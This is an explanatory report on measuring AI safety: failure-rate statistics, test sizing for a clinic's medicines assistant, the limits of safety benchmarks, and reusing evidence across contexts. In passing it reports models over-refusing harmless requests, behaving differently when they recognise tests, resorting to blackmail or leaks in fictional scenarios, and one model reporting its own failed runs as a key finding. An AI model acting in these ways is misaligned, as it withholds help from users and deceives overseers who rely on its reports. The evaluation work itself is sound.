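The required level depends on how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown function may fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed, which requires level 3. If a separate relief valve would prevent nine out of ten of the bursts that the shutdown function fails to prevent, the function may fail once in 200 times, and level 2 is enough. Drug B's medium rating rests on the same reasoning, but uses the words "high" and "low" instead of numbers.

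The comparison with AI is limited because the failure rates in IEC 61508 apply chiefly to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Software does not wear out, but if it has a design fault, every copy fails whenever it receives the triggering input. For such faults, the standard prescribes stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels and does not require engineers to measure a failure rate.

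A failure rate is meaningful for software because inputs arrive with some probability, but the rate holds only for a particular mix of inputs.

### How many tests a target requires

A target failure rate has the advantage that it implies a minimum number of tests. Call the rate p, and suppose that each test is an independent draw from real use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want this chance to be no more than 5% if the system only just misses its target, so they solve:

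(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the exact formula, a target of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 tests without a failure, and a target of 1 in a million requires about 3 million.

Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the whole test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a system that passes meets the target can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the system would meet the target.

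One failure raises the requirement considerably. Testers then need the combined chance of no failures and exactly one failure to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For 1 in 1,000, the answer is about 4,740 tests. Two failures would raise it to about 6,300.

Before testing starts, teams should decide how many failures to allow. Suppose a team plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and extends the run to 4,740 as if it had planned that number from the start. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses can now pass with either no failures in 2,995 tests or one in 4,740, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The chance keeps rising if the team extends the run after each further failure.

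A test that allows no failures can also reject systems that are safer than required. If the target is 1 failure in 1,000 uses, a system with half that failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. A system with a tenth of the target rate would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. A developer who expects a failure rate close to the target should therefore plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

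### Failures too rare to measure

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

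A company can accumulate such mileage faster by putting many cars into commercial service, but then the public takes part in the test. The software will probably also change in the meantime, and the miles an old version drove are only indirect evidence about a new one.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argues that testing can't feasibly show that software meets very low failure rates. A typical target for flight-control software is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 of them.

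Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but concluded that this too would require an impractical amount of testing at such low rates. They also examined redundancy, which would let testers calculate a very low failure rate instead of measuring it. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 uses, a rate testers could establish in an afternoon, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million uses.

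Separately written programs may not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly and different programmers make mistakes on them. Butler and Finelli argue that testers could confirm independence at very low failure rates only by observing how often the programs fail together, which requires the same testing they were trying to avoid.

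The same objection applies to a common argument that an AI product is safe. A developer might argue that the model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times and that a second model, which checks the answers, misses one in 1,000 of the dangerous ones, so only one answer in a million is dangerous and reaches a user. If both models were trained on similar text, they may well fail on the same questions. If the overlap is complete, the checker catches none of the dangerous answers, and the rate stays at 1 in 1,000.

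Butler and Finelli's argument is about what testers can learn by observing a system's behaviour from outside, so it does not rule out evidence from the system's design. For example, a dispensing machine that holds only one day's tablets cannot release a month's supply, whatever its software does. When the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure, a safety claim has to rest largely on evidence from the design.

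### Dependent tests and imperfect graders

Computers can run 3 million chatbot conversations in parallel, but the formula also requires that the conversations be independent draws from real use and that a person or program grade each one correctly.

Testers often stretch a small set of questions by rewording them. Suppose they take 300 real questions and write ten versions of each, to make 3,000 tests. If the assistant understands one version, it will probably understand the other nine. A standard approximation for the effective number of tests is

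n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 545. A run without failures then supports a failure rate of about 1 in 180, not 1 in 1,000. If ρ is 1, the extra versions add nothing, and 300 questions support only 1 in 100.

Asking one question 3,000 times would show how much the answers to that question vary, but almost nothing about how the system answers other questions. Tests that look unrelated can also depend on the same condition. If they all run while the leaflet library is working, none of them can show what happens when it is offline.

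Grading errors also increase the number of tests required. If a grader catches a share s of the dangerous answers, failures that occur at rate p appear in the results at rate sp, and the required number of tests becomes 3/(sp). For a target of 1 in 1,000, a grader who catches 80% of failures raises the number from 2,995 to about 3,740, and one who catches half raises it to about 5,990. False alarms are a smaller problem because a person can check them. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, a pharmacist has about 30 extra conversations to read in a test of 2,995.

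The share s is hard to measure because real failures are rare. Innolitics, which favours automated grading, proposes having experts label about 1,000 of 10,000 reports and using them to train a language model to judge the rest. It has also described a check in which engineers and radiologists audit the automated grader and require acceptance rates above 95%. A grader can pass that check while missing every rare failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 conversations contains about one failure, so a grader that approved everything would agree with the experts 99.9% of the time.

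A better method is to test the grader on answers that experts already know to be dangerous. If it catches 29 out of 29, the same formula as before gives 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such answers. The planted errors must resemble the ones the system really makes, since a grader may spot a tenfold overdose but miss an omitted warning. The grader should also be independent of the system. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper would call for independence from both the device's sponsor and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model.

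### Grading the medicines assistant and sizing its test

The medicines assistant belongs with Drug A on the FDA's matrix. Its influence is high because patients may act on its answers alone. The leaflet and the daytime phone line would lower that influence only if most patients consulted them first, and the team has no evidence that they do. The consequence is also high because a wrong answer about warfarin can kill. On the 2026 paper's axes, the assistant gives information that directs action, with consequences that range from limited to severe depending on the question.

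That range suggests different levels of rigour for different questions. Scales in the manner of V&V 40 might lead to the following goals.

| Factor | Goal for storage questions | Goal for questions about doses and combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Pharmacists write typical ones | Random draw from past calls and messages, including vague ones |
| Number of questions | A few hundred | The number that the target failure rate requires |
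| System under test | The assistant in a test environment | The release version in the app, with the medicines list and leaflets connected |
| Grading | Automated, with spot checks | Pharmacists read every answer, or use a grader whose miss rate they have measured |
| What patients do next | A stated assumption | Observation of real users |

The team would have to sort questions by consequence and not by topic alone. "Can I leave my insulin in the car?" is a storage question, but heat can spoil insulin, and a patient who injects spoiled insulin could become seriously ill. When in doubt, the team should put a question in the stricter column.

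A first test might use the 1,000 questions already planned, 25 in each of 40 groups. If the groups were equally common in real use and the assistant made no dangerous errors, the result would suggest that fewer than about 1 in 330 answers overall are dangerous. For any single group, such as Spanish-speaking carers who ask about combinations of several medicines, 25 answers without a dangerous error rule out only rates above about 11%. A test of this size can find gross faults, but it cannot show that the assistant is safe for each group.

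The clinics have to decide how much harm they would tolerate before they can choose the size of the test. At 10,000 conversations a week, the assistant will hold 520,000 a year. If the clinics would accept at most one serious injury or death a year, the failure rate must not exceed 1 in 520,000. By the rule of three, the test would then need about 1.56 million conversations without a failure. Pharmacists would need 78,000 hours to grade them at three minutes each.

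Graders can only count dangerous answers, and not every dangerous answer leads to harm. Suppose that half of the patients who receive one act on it without checking, and that one in 50 of those who act suffers serious harm. Then one dangerous answer in 100 ends in serious harm, and the assistant can be allowed at most one dangerous answer in every 5,200 conversations. Showing that it meets this limit requires about 15,600 tests with no recorded dangerous answer, or 780 hours of grading. If the graders catch only 90% of dangerous answers, the number of tests rises to about 17,300. If the team also wants to allow for one recorded failure, it rises to about 27,400.

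Two assumptions made the test a hundred times smaller, so each needs its own evidence. If serious harm befalls one in ten, rather than one in 50, of the patients who act on a dangerous answer, the test grows from 15,600 conversations to about 78,000. The team can watch patients use the system to learn how often they check an answer. The chance of harm depends on the medicine, and clinicians can estimate it from what they know about overdoses and interactions.

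A yearly limit on harm also allows a higher risk per conversation when a product is used less. If the clinics began with 500 conversations a week, the same limit of one serious harm a year would allow a failure rate 20 times as high, and a test of about 780 conversations would be enough. The total harm would be no greater, but each patient would face 20 times the risk. The clinics should therefore set a limit per conversation as well as a yearly one.

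Changing the system may cost less than running a bigger test. If a pharmacist approved every answer before the patient saw it, and caught nine out of ten dangerous ones, the tolerable rate of dangerous answers from the assistant would rise to 1 in 520, and about 1,560 tests with no dangerous answers would support it. This holds only if the pharmacist's errors are independent of the assistant's. A pharmacist who relied on the same outdated list of medicines as the assistant would miss the same interactions.

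For known interactions, the team could also have a conventional program, rather than the model, decide when to warn the patient. The program would look up each pair of medicines in a table and add a fixed warning to the answer if they interact. With 500 medicines there are 124,750 pairs, and a computer can test every one, so this step needs no statistical inference. The team would still need sampled conversations to check that the assistant recognises which medicines a patient means, including when the patient misspells a brand name or writes "the little white heart pill".

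## What general safety benchmarks can and cannot show

Before the clinics' project team pays for thousands of test conversations, it will probably look at the safety scores that the model's developer has already published. Suppose the developer reports that the model refused 388 of the 400 harmful requests in a benchmark, or 97%. To get from this score to "safe to deploy", the team has to make four inferences:

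1. From items to construct: the 400 requests represent the property that the benchmark's authors set out to measure, such as harmlessness.
2. From score to behaviour: the 97% reflects that property, and not the scoring rule or some other ability.
3. From behaviour to harm: a model that refuses more of these requests causes less harm.
4. From test conditions to real use: the model behaves the same way inside the assistant, in conversation with patients.

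A conclusion about a system's safety is unsupported if any inference it depends on is wrong. For example, a benchmark made up of requests for weapons and malware may measure refusal perfectly without measuring whether the system's advice on warfarin is safe.

### From items to construct

A benchmark's items are a sample of everything its authors could have asked. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how authors choose that sample. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language-model benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested terms, such as "harmlessness". Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, and 12%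 relied entirely on easily obtained data.

Data chosen for convenience can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it will not predict how the model handles larger numbers. The figures in their review cover benchmarks of all kinds, of which only about 8% concerned alignment. The figures are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

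In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks they covered. Of these, 170 (81%) tested for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that people had anticipated but did not fully understand. Five covered problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety issues, and two looked for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 of the 210 stated which risks they left out. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise reading the counts as trends.

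A benchmark that tests a fixed list of known risks supports conclusions only about those risks. This is not a defect in itself, since car makers also crash-test against a fixed list. But the clinics cannot tell what a score leaves out unless the benchmark's developers documented it, and outsiders often lack even basic information about a benchmark. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October the research group Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on four others.

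### From score to behaviour

Even with well-chosen items, the scoring rule can reward the wrong thing. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did (agents are systems that take actions through software tools) and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall R, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

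F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

R-Judge has 571 records, of which 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that five of the 21 models they tested had a lower F1 than this, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

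A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. In AgentHarm, another benchmark for agents, an agent is rated safer the less of a harmful task it completes. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks, and the safest by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored 30% on a set of hard four-option science questions, barely better than guessing. Its AgentHarm score does not show whether it declined the harmful tasks or failed at them. The same model came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, where it got only 4% of them right, so a developer choosing by that measure would reject the model that AgentHarm rated safest.

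Wang and colleagues do not think this makes either benchmark invalid, because the two measure different behaviours. They object to using one score in place of another. They ran each model once per benchmark, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rankings may change. Their results also show that comparing only a few models can mislead. Among seven models, a good AgentHarm score seemed to go with poor recognition of harmless records (a rank correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models there was almost no correlation (+0.02).

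*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. If so, a developer can present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested a wider version of this idea on 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and compared the resulting model rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too similar and four because of formatting problems.

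The results partly confirm the 2024 finding. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. This held for models released before and after October 2024. The bias benchmark BBQ shows how this can happen. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

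Refusal was an exception, because models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on over-refusal, which means refusing harmless ones. A model with the 97% score could therefore also refuse to tell a patient how many paracetamol tablets are too many, so the clinics would need both scores.

Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. Benchmark scores may therefore partly reflect how well a model's style suits the grader.

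A safety score that tracks capability can still be useful, because an assistant that knows more pharmacology may well give safer advice. But it is a mistake to count the same ability twice, once as knowledge and again as safety. The clinics also can't assume that safety rises with capability. Among about 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, those with better scores on knowledge tests completed more simulated retail-service tasks but were also more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios.

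### From behaviour to harm

Even if a model refuses 97% of harmful requests, the harm still depends on how it responds to the other 3%. A pass-or-fail rate counts twelve rude jokes the same as twelve recommendations of a fatal dose. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels they used. Few people have checked how toxicity scores relate to the harm users experience, so halving a score can't be assumed to halve the harm.

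Frequency matters as well, but a benchmark score usually gives every item equal weight. Yu and colleagues propose a partial correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each type of request was. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real use, and 95.1% of requests involving hate or toxicity, which made up 0.14%. It would therefore comply with a self-harm request about once in 91,000 uses and with a hateful one about once in 15,000, a sixfold difference despite the similar refusal scores. The correction accounts for how often the model would comply but not for how much harm results, and one answer about self-harm may do more damage than six hateful ones. The clinics' patients would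 also send a different mix of requests.

A benchmark's failure rate is not generally a safe lower bound on the risk in deployment, although Yu and colleagues also suggest treating it as one. Their own correction reduced a 4.9% failure rate on hateful requests to less than 0.01% of all uses, because most people never make such requests. Benchmark authors tend to collect difficult or hostile items, and the failure rate can be far above or far below the rate in a particular product.

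Further steps separate a bad output from its consequences. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiplied a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to provoke a failure (1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year, and average damages of $31,591, which gives roughly $14,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and an error of the same proportion in any of the other four numbers would change the result just as much.

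A chatbot's total potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark of replies to teenagers in distress, two chatbots' models each fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5% of cases about a suicide attempt. Yet Yu and colleagues estimated that one chatbot caused about 14 times as much potential harm as the other, largely because they assumed it had about 20 times as many teenage users. That difference would matter to a health ministry but not to a teenager choosing between the two.

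Refusal can also do harm, for example if a patient who has taken a double dose of insulin never hears "call an ambulance".

### From test conditions to real use

Most benchmark items bear little resemblance to a conversation with a patient. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 safety benchmarks (68%) used isolated, single exchanges. Bean and colleagues found in their wider review that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the AI. The paper argues that static benchmarks cannot give assurances about different domains or groups of users. Experiments that change the user or the domain can test this claim directly.

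Benchmarks that test single exchanges miss failures that build up over a conversation. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how attackers can spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking messages and learn from each refusal. The medicines assistant could fail in a similar way without an attacker. A patient might ask about ibuprofen, get a correct general answer, and mention taking warfarin four messages later, after the assistant has already approved the tablets.

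Once a benchmark is public, its items may end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on those items but not necessarily on similar ones. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which can change their behaviour. This is a problem for tests of deployed systems too.

People who build safety benchmarks know about these gaps. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). The developers said that benchmarks should help to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but none used published benchmarks in the safety evaluations they described. Those in industry relied on user logs, feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. One developer thought that companies published safety benchmarks partly for public relations, and another feared that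 the benchmarks gave "a false sense" of safety. Only one regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. Another had planned to, but lost the incentive because nobody reported whether they were using it.

A sample of five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common these views are. Still, benchmark developers have more reason than most to think well of benchmarks, so their choice of other methods for their own work suggests that benchmarks have limits. These other methods also have a weakness, because companies rarely let outsiders see them.

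Epoch AI has directly compared general scores with performance in one workplace, though the comparison concerns capability rather than safety. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On tasks from Epoch's own work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

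Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of testing in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave models tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and scored the results against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Such tasks can expose mistakes that a model has no opportunity to make on an exam question. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

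In the earlier round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, although Astra ranked higher on the index. That round had only 11 tasks, all from one employer, so a different set of tasks could produce a different gap. The comparison is good evidence that two models with similar general scores can differ considerably in a specific job. We would need separate evidence to know whether safety scores diverge in the same way.

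### Checking the claim against the score

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), sets out three steps for checking whether a score supports a claim. The evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), or a construct, which it cannot (such as intelligence). The evaluator then states the claim, and finally checks whether the evidence supports it, using five types of validity as a checklist.

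Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of them correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues judge that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. To claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences, a developer would need evidence from other fields and from open-ended questions. They consider a claim of general reasoning ability mostly unsupported, since it would require evidence from different types of reasoning and from outside science.

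The brief focuses on capability, but its method is also meant for claims about risk. Here is how the checklist might apply to the 97% refusal score.

| Type of validity | Claim: the model refuses requests like those in the benchmark | Claim: patients who use the assistant will rarely come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Content: do the items cover the relevant cases? | Yes, if the authors sampled them from a defined set | No, unless they include doses, combinations and missed tablets |
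| Criterion: do the results agree with an accepted standard? | Compare the grader with experts on a sample of answers | Compare the score with pharmacists' verdicts on real conversations |
| Construct: does the score reflect the intended property? | Check over-refusal and the effect of the scoring format | Refusal is the wrong property for most questions, which need a correct answer |
| External: does the result hold in other settings? | Repeat with new wording and other settings | Repeat in the app, with patients |
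| Consequential: what happens when people act on the score? | Buyers may mistake it for a verdict on safety in general | The clinics may cut back the pharmacist phone line |

The ratings still depend on judgement. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own scoring of GPQA subjective, and two reviewers could disagree about how much evidence any row needs. The method is most useful for identifying public claims that go further than the research supports.

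### The case for general benchmarks

These criticisms apply to drawing conclusions about safety in use from a benchmark score. Benchmarks also have more modest uses, and several of these remain largely sound despite the criticisms.

The first advantage of general benchmarks is that they take fewer resources per system. The computing for Desai and colleagues' study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks included about 1,050 hours on high-end chips, while the clinics' smaller plan would take 780 hours of pharmacists' time for a single system. Large suites can still be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of chip time, even though two companies waived their charges.

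Testers can cut the cost further with item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If θ equals b, the model passes half the time. If a is 2 and θ is one unit above b, it passes 88% of the time. An item that every model passes does little to rank them, so testers can drop it. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this form to data that include 82 models' answers to the same 5,694 items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes cutting several benchmarks by 97–99%, which makes it practical to test a model repeatedly during development and lets small auditors test more models.

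A shortened test can replace the full one for ranking models, but not for finding rare failures. If a model passes all 30 items of a shortened test, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10, by the rule of three. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also cautions that reproducing the full test's score with a short test does not show that either test predicts safety in deployment.

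Fixed items also allow a fair comparison. When two developers each test their own model on their own questions, a difference in scores could come from the models or the questions. With a shared benchmark, the difference can be attributed to the models if the testers use the same settings and the gap is too large to be chance. Suppose one model refuses 97% of 400 requests and another refuses 95%. If their failures are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

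Benchmarks are useful for early screening because a bad result is often more informative than a good one. If a candidate model describes suicide methods to anyone who asks, the clinics can reject it before connecting it to patient records. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers who find risks before deployment have more ways to reduce them, at lower cost. A model that passes moves on to the next stage of evaluation.

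General safety benchmarks may be best suited to detecting regressions, where an update makes a model worse. The team can compare the old and new versions on the same items with the same settings, even if the score does not predict harm exactly. Suppose the old version passes 970 of 1,000 items and the new one passes 950, with 30 items changing from pass to fail and 10 from fail to pass. If the update had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of 30 or more of the 40 changes being from pass to fail would be about 1 in 900. Even a benchmark that nearly every model passes can reveal a decline in this way, although it has little room to show improvement. The check stops working if developers train the new version on the items.

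Some hazards also come more from the model than from any one product. If 300 products use a model that gives instructions for making a nerve agent, all 300 teams can learn from one test what their filters have to catch, without each repeating the work. A general test needs hardly any adjustment for context when the material is harmful in any setting, as child sexual abuse images are. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a fixed list of prompts may omit one that would elicit harmful material.

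Finally, outsiders can check results on public benchmarks. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues valued these benchmarks as a way to hold companies accountable independently of the companies' own work. An internal evaluation may be closer to real use, but a patient group or a rival laboratory usually cannot repeat it.

### Claims a score can support

The developer's 388 refusals out of 400 can support several claims, some of which need further evidence.

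| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| This version refused 388 of these 400 requests | A record of the version, date, settings and grader |
| It would fail to refuse between about 1.7% and 5.2% of requests from the same source (95% confidence) | Random selection of the items from that source, and a grader whose errors are known to be few |
| It refuses more of these requests than a rival model | The rival's results under the same conditions, and a gap too large to be chance |
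| It refuses fewer than the previous version did | The previous version's results, compared item by item |
| It can produce a particular kind of dangerous answer | One failure that an expert has confirmed |
| It will refuse harmful requests from the clinics' patients | Tests in the app, with requests that patients really make |
| The assistant will seriously harm at most one patient in 520,000 conversations | Nearly everything: correct advice, patients' behaviour, the chance of injury and the mix of questions |

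The clinics care most about the last claim, and the benchmark provides the least evidence for it. They can still use the developer's result to shortlist the model. If the developer also releases the 12 failures, the team can consider whether a patient might write something similar. Even one request for a lethal combination of common painkillers among them would be worth adding to the test questions, whatever the overall score.

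## When evidence from one context counts in another

Suppose the clinics have tested and released the medicines assistant, and an antenatal clinic asks to use it too. Repeating every test would take hundreds of hours of pharmacists' time. But the original results come from clinics where only about one user in 100 is pregnant, so the antenatal clinic has to work out how much of that evidence still counts.

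### Applicability analysis

*Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues, 2017) presents a step-by-step method for assessing applicability, which is how relevant existing evidence is to a context of use. The method was developed for simulations of the body, which researchers often cannot check in the setting where doctors will use them, for ethical, technical or financial reasons. It breaks the broad question of applicability into narrower ones that researchers can answer with evidence or expert judgement.

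Luraghi, Bridio and colleagues (2021), in *Applicability analysis to evaluate credibility of an In Silico Thrombectomy procedure*, applied the method's twelve steps to a simulation of clot removal, in which a doctor pulls a clot out of a brain artery with a mesh device. The first seven steps are to describe the real procedure, a laboratory experiment, and a simulation of each. The next four are to assess the similarities and differences, and the last is to reach a verdict.

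The simulation was meant for virtual trials with up to hundreds of patients, three devices, and clots of varying size and composition. The main experiment used one device, an artificial clot made from sheep's blood, and a silicone artery of average dimensions. One person ran it three times. Real arteries vary in shape, stretch differently from silicone, and have brain tissue around them. For each difference between the experiment and the intended use, an analyst needs either a reason to think it doesn't matter or further evidence. Luraghi and colleagues could draw on smaller experiments for some of these differences, including compression tests on both main types of clot.

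The measured quantity needs the same scrutiny. The experiment and the intended use both concerned whether the clot came out, so the quantity matched. But the simulation could not represent a clot breaking apart, so the comparison provided no evidence about that hazard.

A judgment about whether evidence applies in another context can be brief. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model*, which concerns tuberculosis treatments, sets a "medium" goal for applicability. The simulated quantity is an accepted biomarker, but the comparison data cover only one vaccine in one clinical trial.

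The antenatal clinic could set out its own gaps like this.

| Aspect | General clinics (tested) | Antenatal clinic | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Release version | Same version and settings | A record of the configuration |
| Users | 1% pregnant | 60% pregnant | Separate results for pregnant users |
| Questions | Mostly about long-term medicines | More about nausea and risks to the baby | Questions from the antenatal clinic's own calls |
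| Harms that count | Injury to the patient | Injury to the patient or the unborn baby | Clinicians regrade the stored answers |
| Use of the output | Some patients phone a pharmacist first | Some may phone a midwife | Observation of users |

Engineers often accept a small gap between the conditions tested and the conditions of use because they expect the resulting error to be small. *In silico trials*, a review of how to assess biomedical models, explains that this assumes a physics-based model's error stays fairly constant over a wide range of inputs and then grows smoothly. There is no such assurance for machine-learning models, and the review concludes that their credibility can be assessed only by induction. A language model may answer correctly about one medicine and dangerously about another with a similar name. According to *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation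 in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024), the FDA's 2023 guidance on simulations does not cover standalone machine-learning models. Applicability analysis is useful for finding gaps in AI evidence, but an analyst cannot dismiss a gap merely because it looks small.

It also depends on describing the new context correctly. In an example adapted from the same review, an analyst underestimates how many steps hip-replacement patients take in a year. The analyst might then show that the evidence applies to that lower level of use, but not that it applies to how much patients actually walk.

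### Reweighting the failure rate

Some gaps can be closed by calculation. Call the tested context A and the new one B, and suppose that input x has the same chance of harm, f(x), in both. If p_A(x) and p_B(x) are how common that input is in each context, the failure rate in B is

F_B = Σ p_B(x) · f(x) = Σ p_A(x) · w(x) · f(x), where w(x) = p_B(x) / p_A(x)

The second form means that testers can estimate B's failure rate from A's results by giving more weight to inputs that are more common in B. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) traces it to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000. If no input is more than W times as common in B as in A, then w(x) never exceeds W, and

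F_B ≤ W · F_A

Evidence from context A counts in context B only if three conditions hold. The system must be the same, with no update to the model. Both contexts must use the same definition of harm. Every input that occurs in B must also occur in A. Even when the first two conditions hold, f(x) can differ between the contexts, because it is the chance of harm and people in B may act differently on the same answer. For now, "failure" means a dangerous answer, whatever the patient does next.

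Suppose the assistant fails 5% of pregnant users and 0.1% of others. At the general clinics, where 1% of users are pregnant, the failure rate is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.149%

At the antenatal clinic, where 60% are pregnant, it is

0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 0.1% = 3.04%

The failure rate at the antenatal clinic is 20 times the rate at the general clinics, although the assistant treats each group exactly as before. Pregnant users are 60 times as common at the antenatal clinic, so W is 60 and the bound is 60 × 0.149%, or 8.94%. This is almost three times the true rate because the bound allows for the possibility that every failure at the general clinics involved a pregnant user, when only about a third did. Someone who knows only the overall rate has to use the bound. Separate results for each group would let them calculate the rate itself, so developers who publish those results make their evidence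 much easier to reuse.

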